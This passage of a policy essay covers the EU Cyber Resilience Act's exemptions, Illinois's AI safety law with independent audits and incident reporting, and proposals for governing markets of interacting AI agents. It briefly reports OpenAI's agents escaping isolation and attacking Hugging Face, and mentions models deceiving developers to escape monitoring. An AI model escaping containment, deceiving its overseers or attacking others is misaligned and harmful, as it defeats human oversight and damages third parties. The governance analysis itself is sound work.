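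Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. National market authorities enforce the rules (The Brussels Times, *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products*). Most other duties, including stewards' limited reporting, start on 11 December 2027. The law is too new to have much of a record. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) notes that no one had formally defined the steward's role before, and that many questions about it remain.

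The Act deliberately leaves gaps. The volunteers behind ArduPilot would have no obligations under it for software they don't monetise, even if someone put that software in a weapon. The Act also excludes products for national security and defence. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements Are Now Live* adds that software used only through a browser is not a covered product, though other EU laws may apply to it. The volunteer exemption seems sensible for ordinary software, because volunteers who feared fines might stop publishing. But it means the Act offers no protection against a free program whose main danger comes from people who run it outside any company.

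### Independent audits in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the third American state, after California and New York, to impose safety duties on large AI developers, and the first to make them hire an independent auditor. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual audits begin a year later. The Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

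The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each of these developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An auditor checks whether the developer has followed the Act and whether its internal controls work. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the public gets a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of the developer receiving the report.

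This gives Bovens's forum information and the ability to ask questions, but its power to impose consequences is weaker. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. OpenAI's search for past incidents cost about $1 million every two days, as much as the largest first penalty. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

Developers also choose and pay their own auditors. The Act forbids either side to have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result, but an auditor may still hope to be hired again. A field experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this matters. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) compared factories that hired their own pollution auditors with factories whose auditors were assigned at random, paid from a central fund and sometimes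 checked. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and their factories polluted less. Illinois could adopt the same system without taking more control over AI research.

The Act does not cover government bodies or lawful activity by the federal government. A smaller company that trains a very large model must still report serious incidents, but faces no civil penalty under the Act for failing to. A developer whose model falls below the computing threshold has no duties, however dangerous the model is.

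Even a covered company need not report everything that goes wrong. It has 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", compared with 15 days in California. The definition mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm, though it also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this materially increases catastrophic risk. The breach of the Medicare portal injured nobody, so the company might not have had to report it even under this law, which seems the best designed to reveal it.

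### Rules for markets of AI agents

Audits of individual companies may miss harm that arises when many companies' AI agents interact. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers whether general intelligence might first appear in a network of such agents. One agent might find company filings, another extract the figures and a third analyse them, doing together what none could do alone. If such a group became generally capable, there might be no single model to test and no obvious moment when it happened.

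Their proposed remedy is to govern the market in which agents trade. These are proposals, and nobody has shown that they work together at scale:

- Each agent has an identity that nobody can forge, tied to a legally identified owner.
- A tamper-proof record lets investigators trace a harmful result through a chain of agents.
- Automatic "circuit breakers" slow or stop trading when activity becomes abnormal, much as stock exchanges do.
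- An agent must deposit money before it takes on risky work, and loses it if an independent overseer finds malice or negligence.
- Owners carry insurance, with higher premiums for riskier agents.

The less likely cheating is to be caught, the larger a deposit has to be to deter it. If an agent's owner could gain $10,000 by cheating and overseers detect one case in five, the deposit must exceed $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable. A deposit that large might keep out small developers who have done nothing wrong.

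The records and identities would help with the problem of many hands by showing investigators whose agents took part, though investigators would still have to work out how much each agent contributed. Tomašev and colleagues suggest treating a group of agents somewhat like a corporation, which the law can hold liable as a whole. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and treats some AI systems as a fourth kind of actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises. It proposes polycentric checks among all four, without claiming that AI systems are persons. For accountability, though, tying each agent to a human or corporate owner seems safer, because an AI system has no money or career to lose if it is blamed.

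All of this depends on keeping agents inside the market, or at least watching every connection to the outside world. OpenAI's agents escaped that kind of isolation before they attacked Hugging Face. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that a market becomes more useful as it gains connections to the real economy, and that each connection gives agents another way out. People could approve important actions, but they couldn't keep up if agents made thousands of requests a minute.

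Somebody would also have to run the identity register, set the thresholds and operate the circuit breakers. *Distributional AGI Safety* concedes that this requires some central enforcement, and that a company, a government or the agents themselves might capture it. Separate organisations could run these parts, each with outside auditors, but they would need to agree quickly when trading had to stop.
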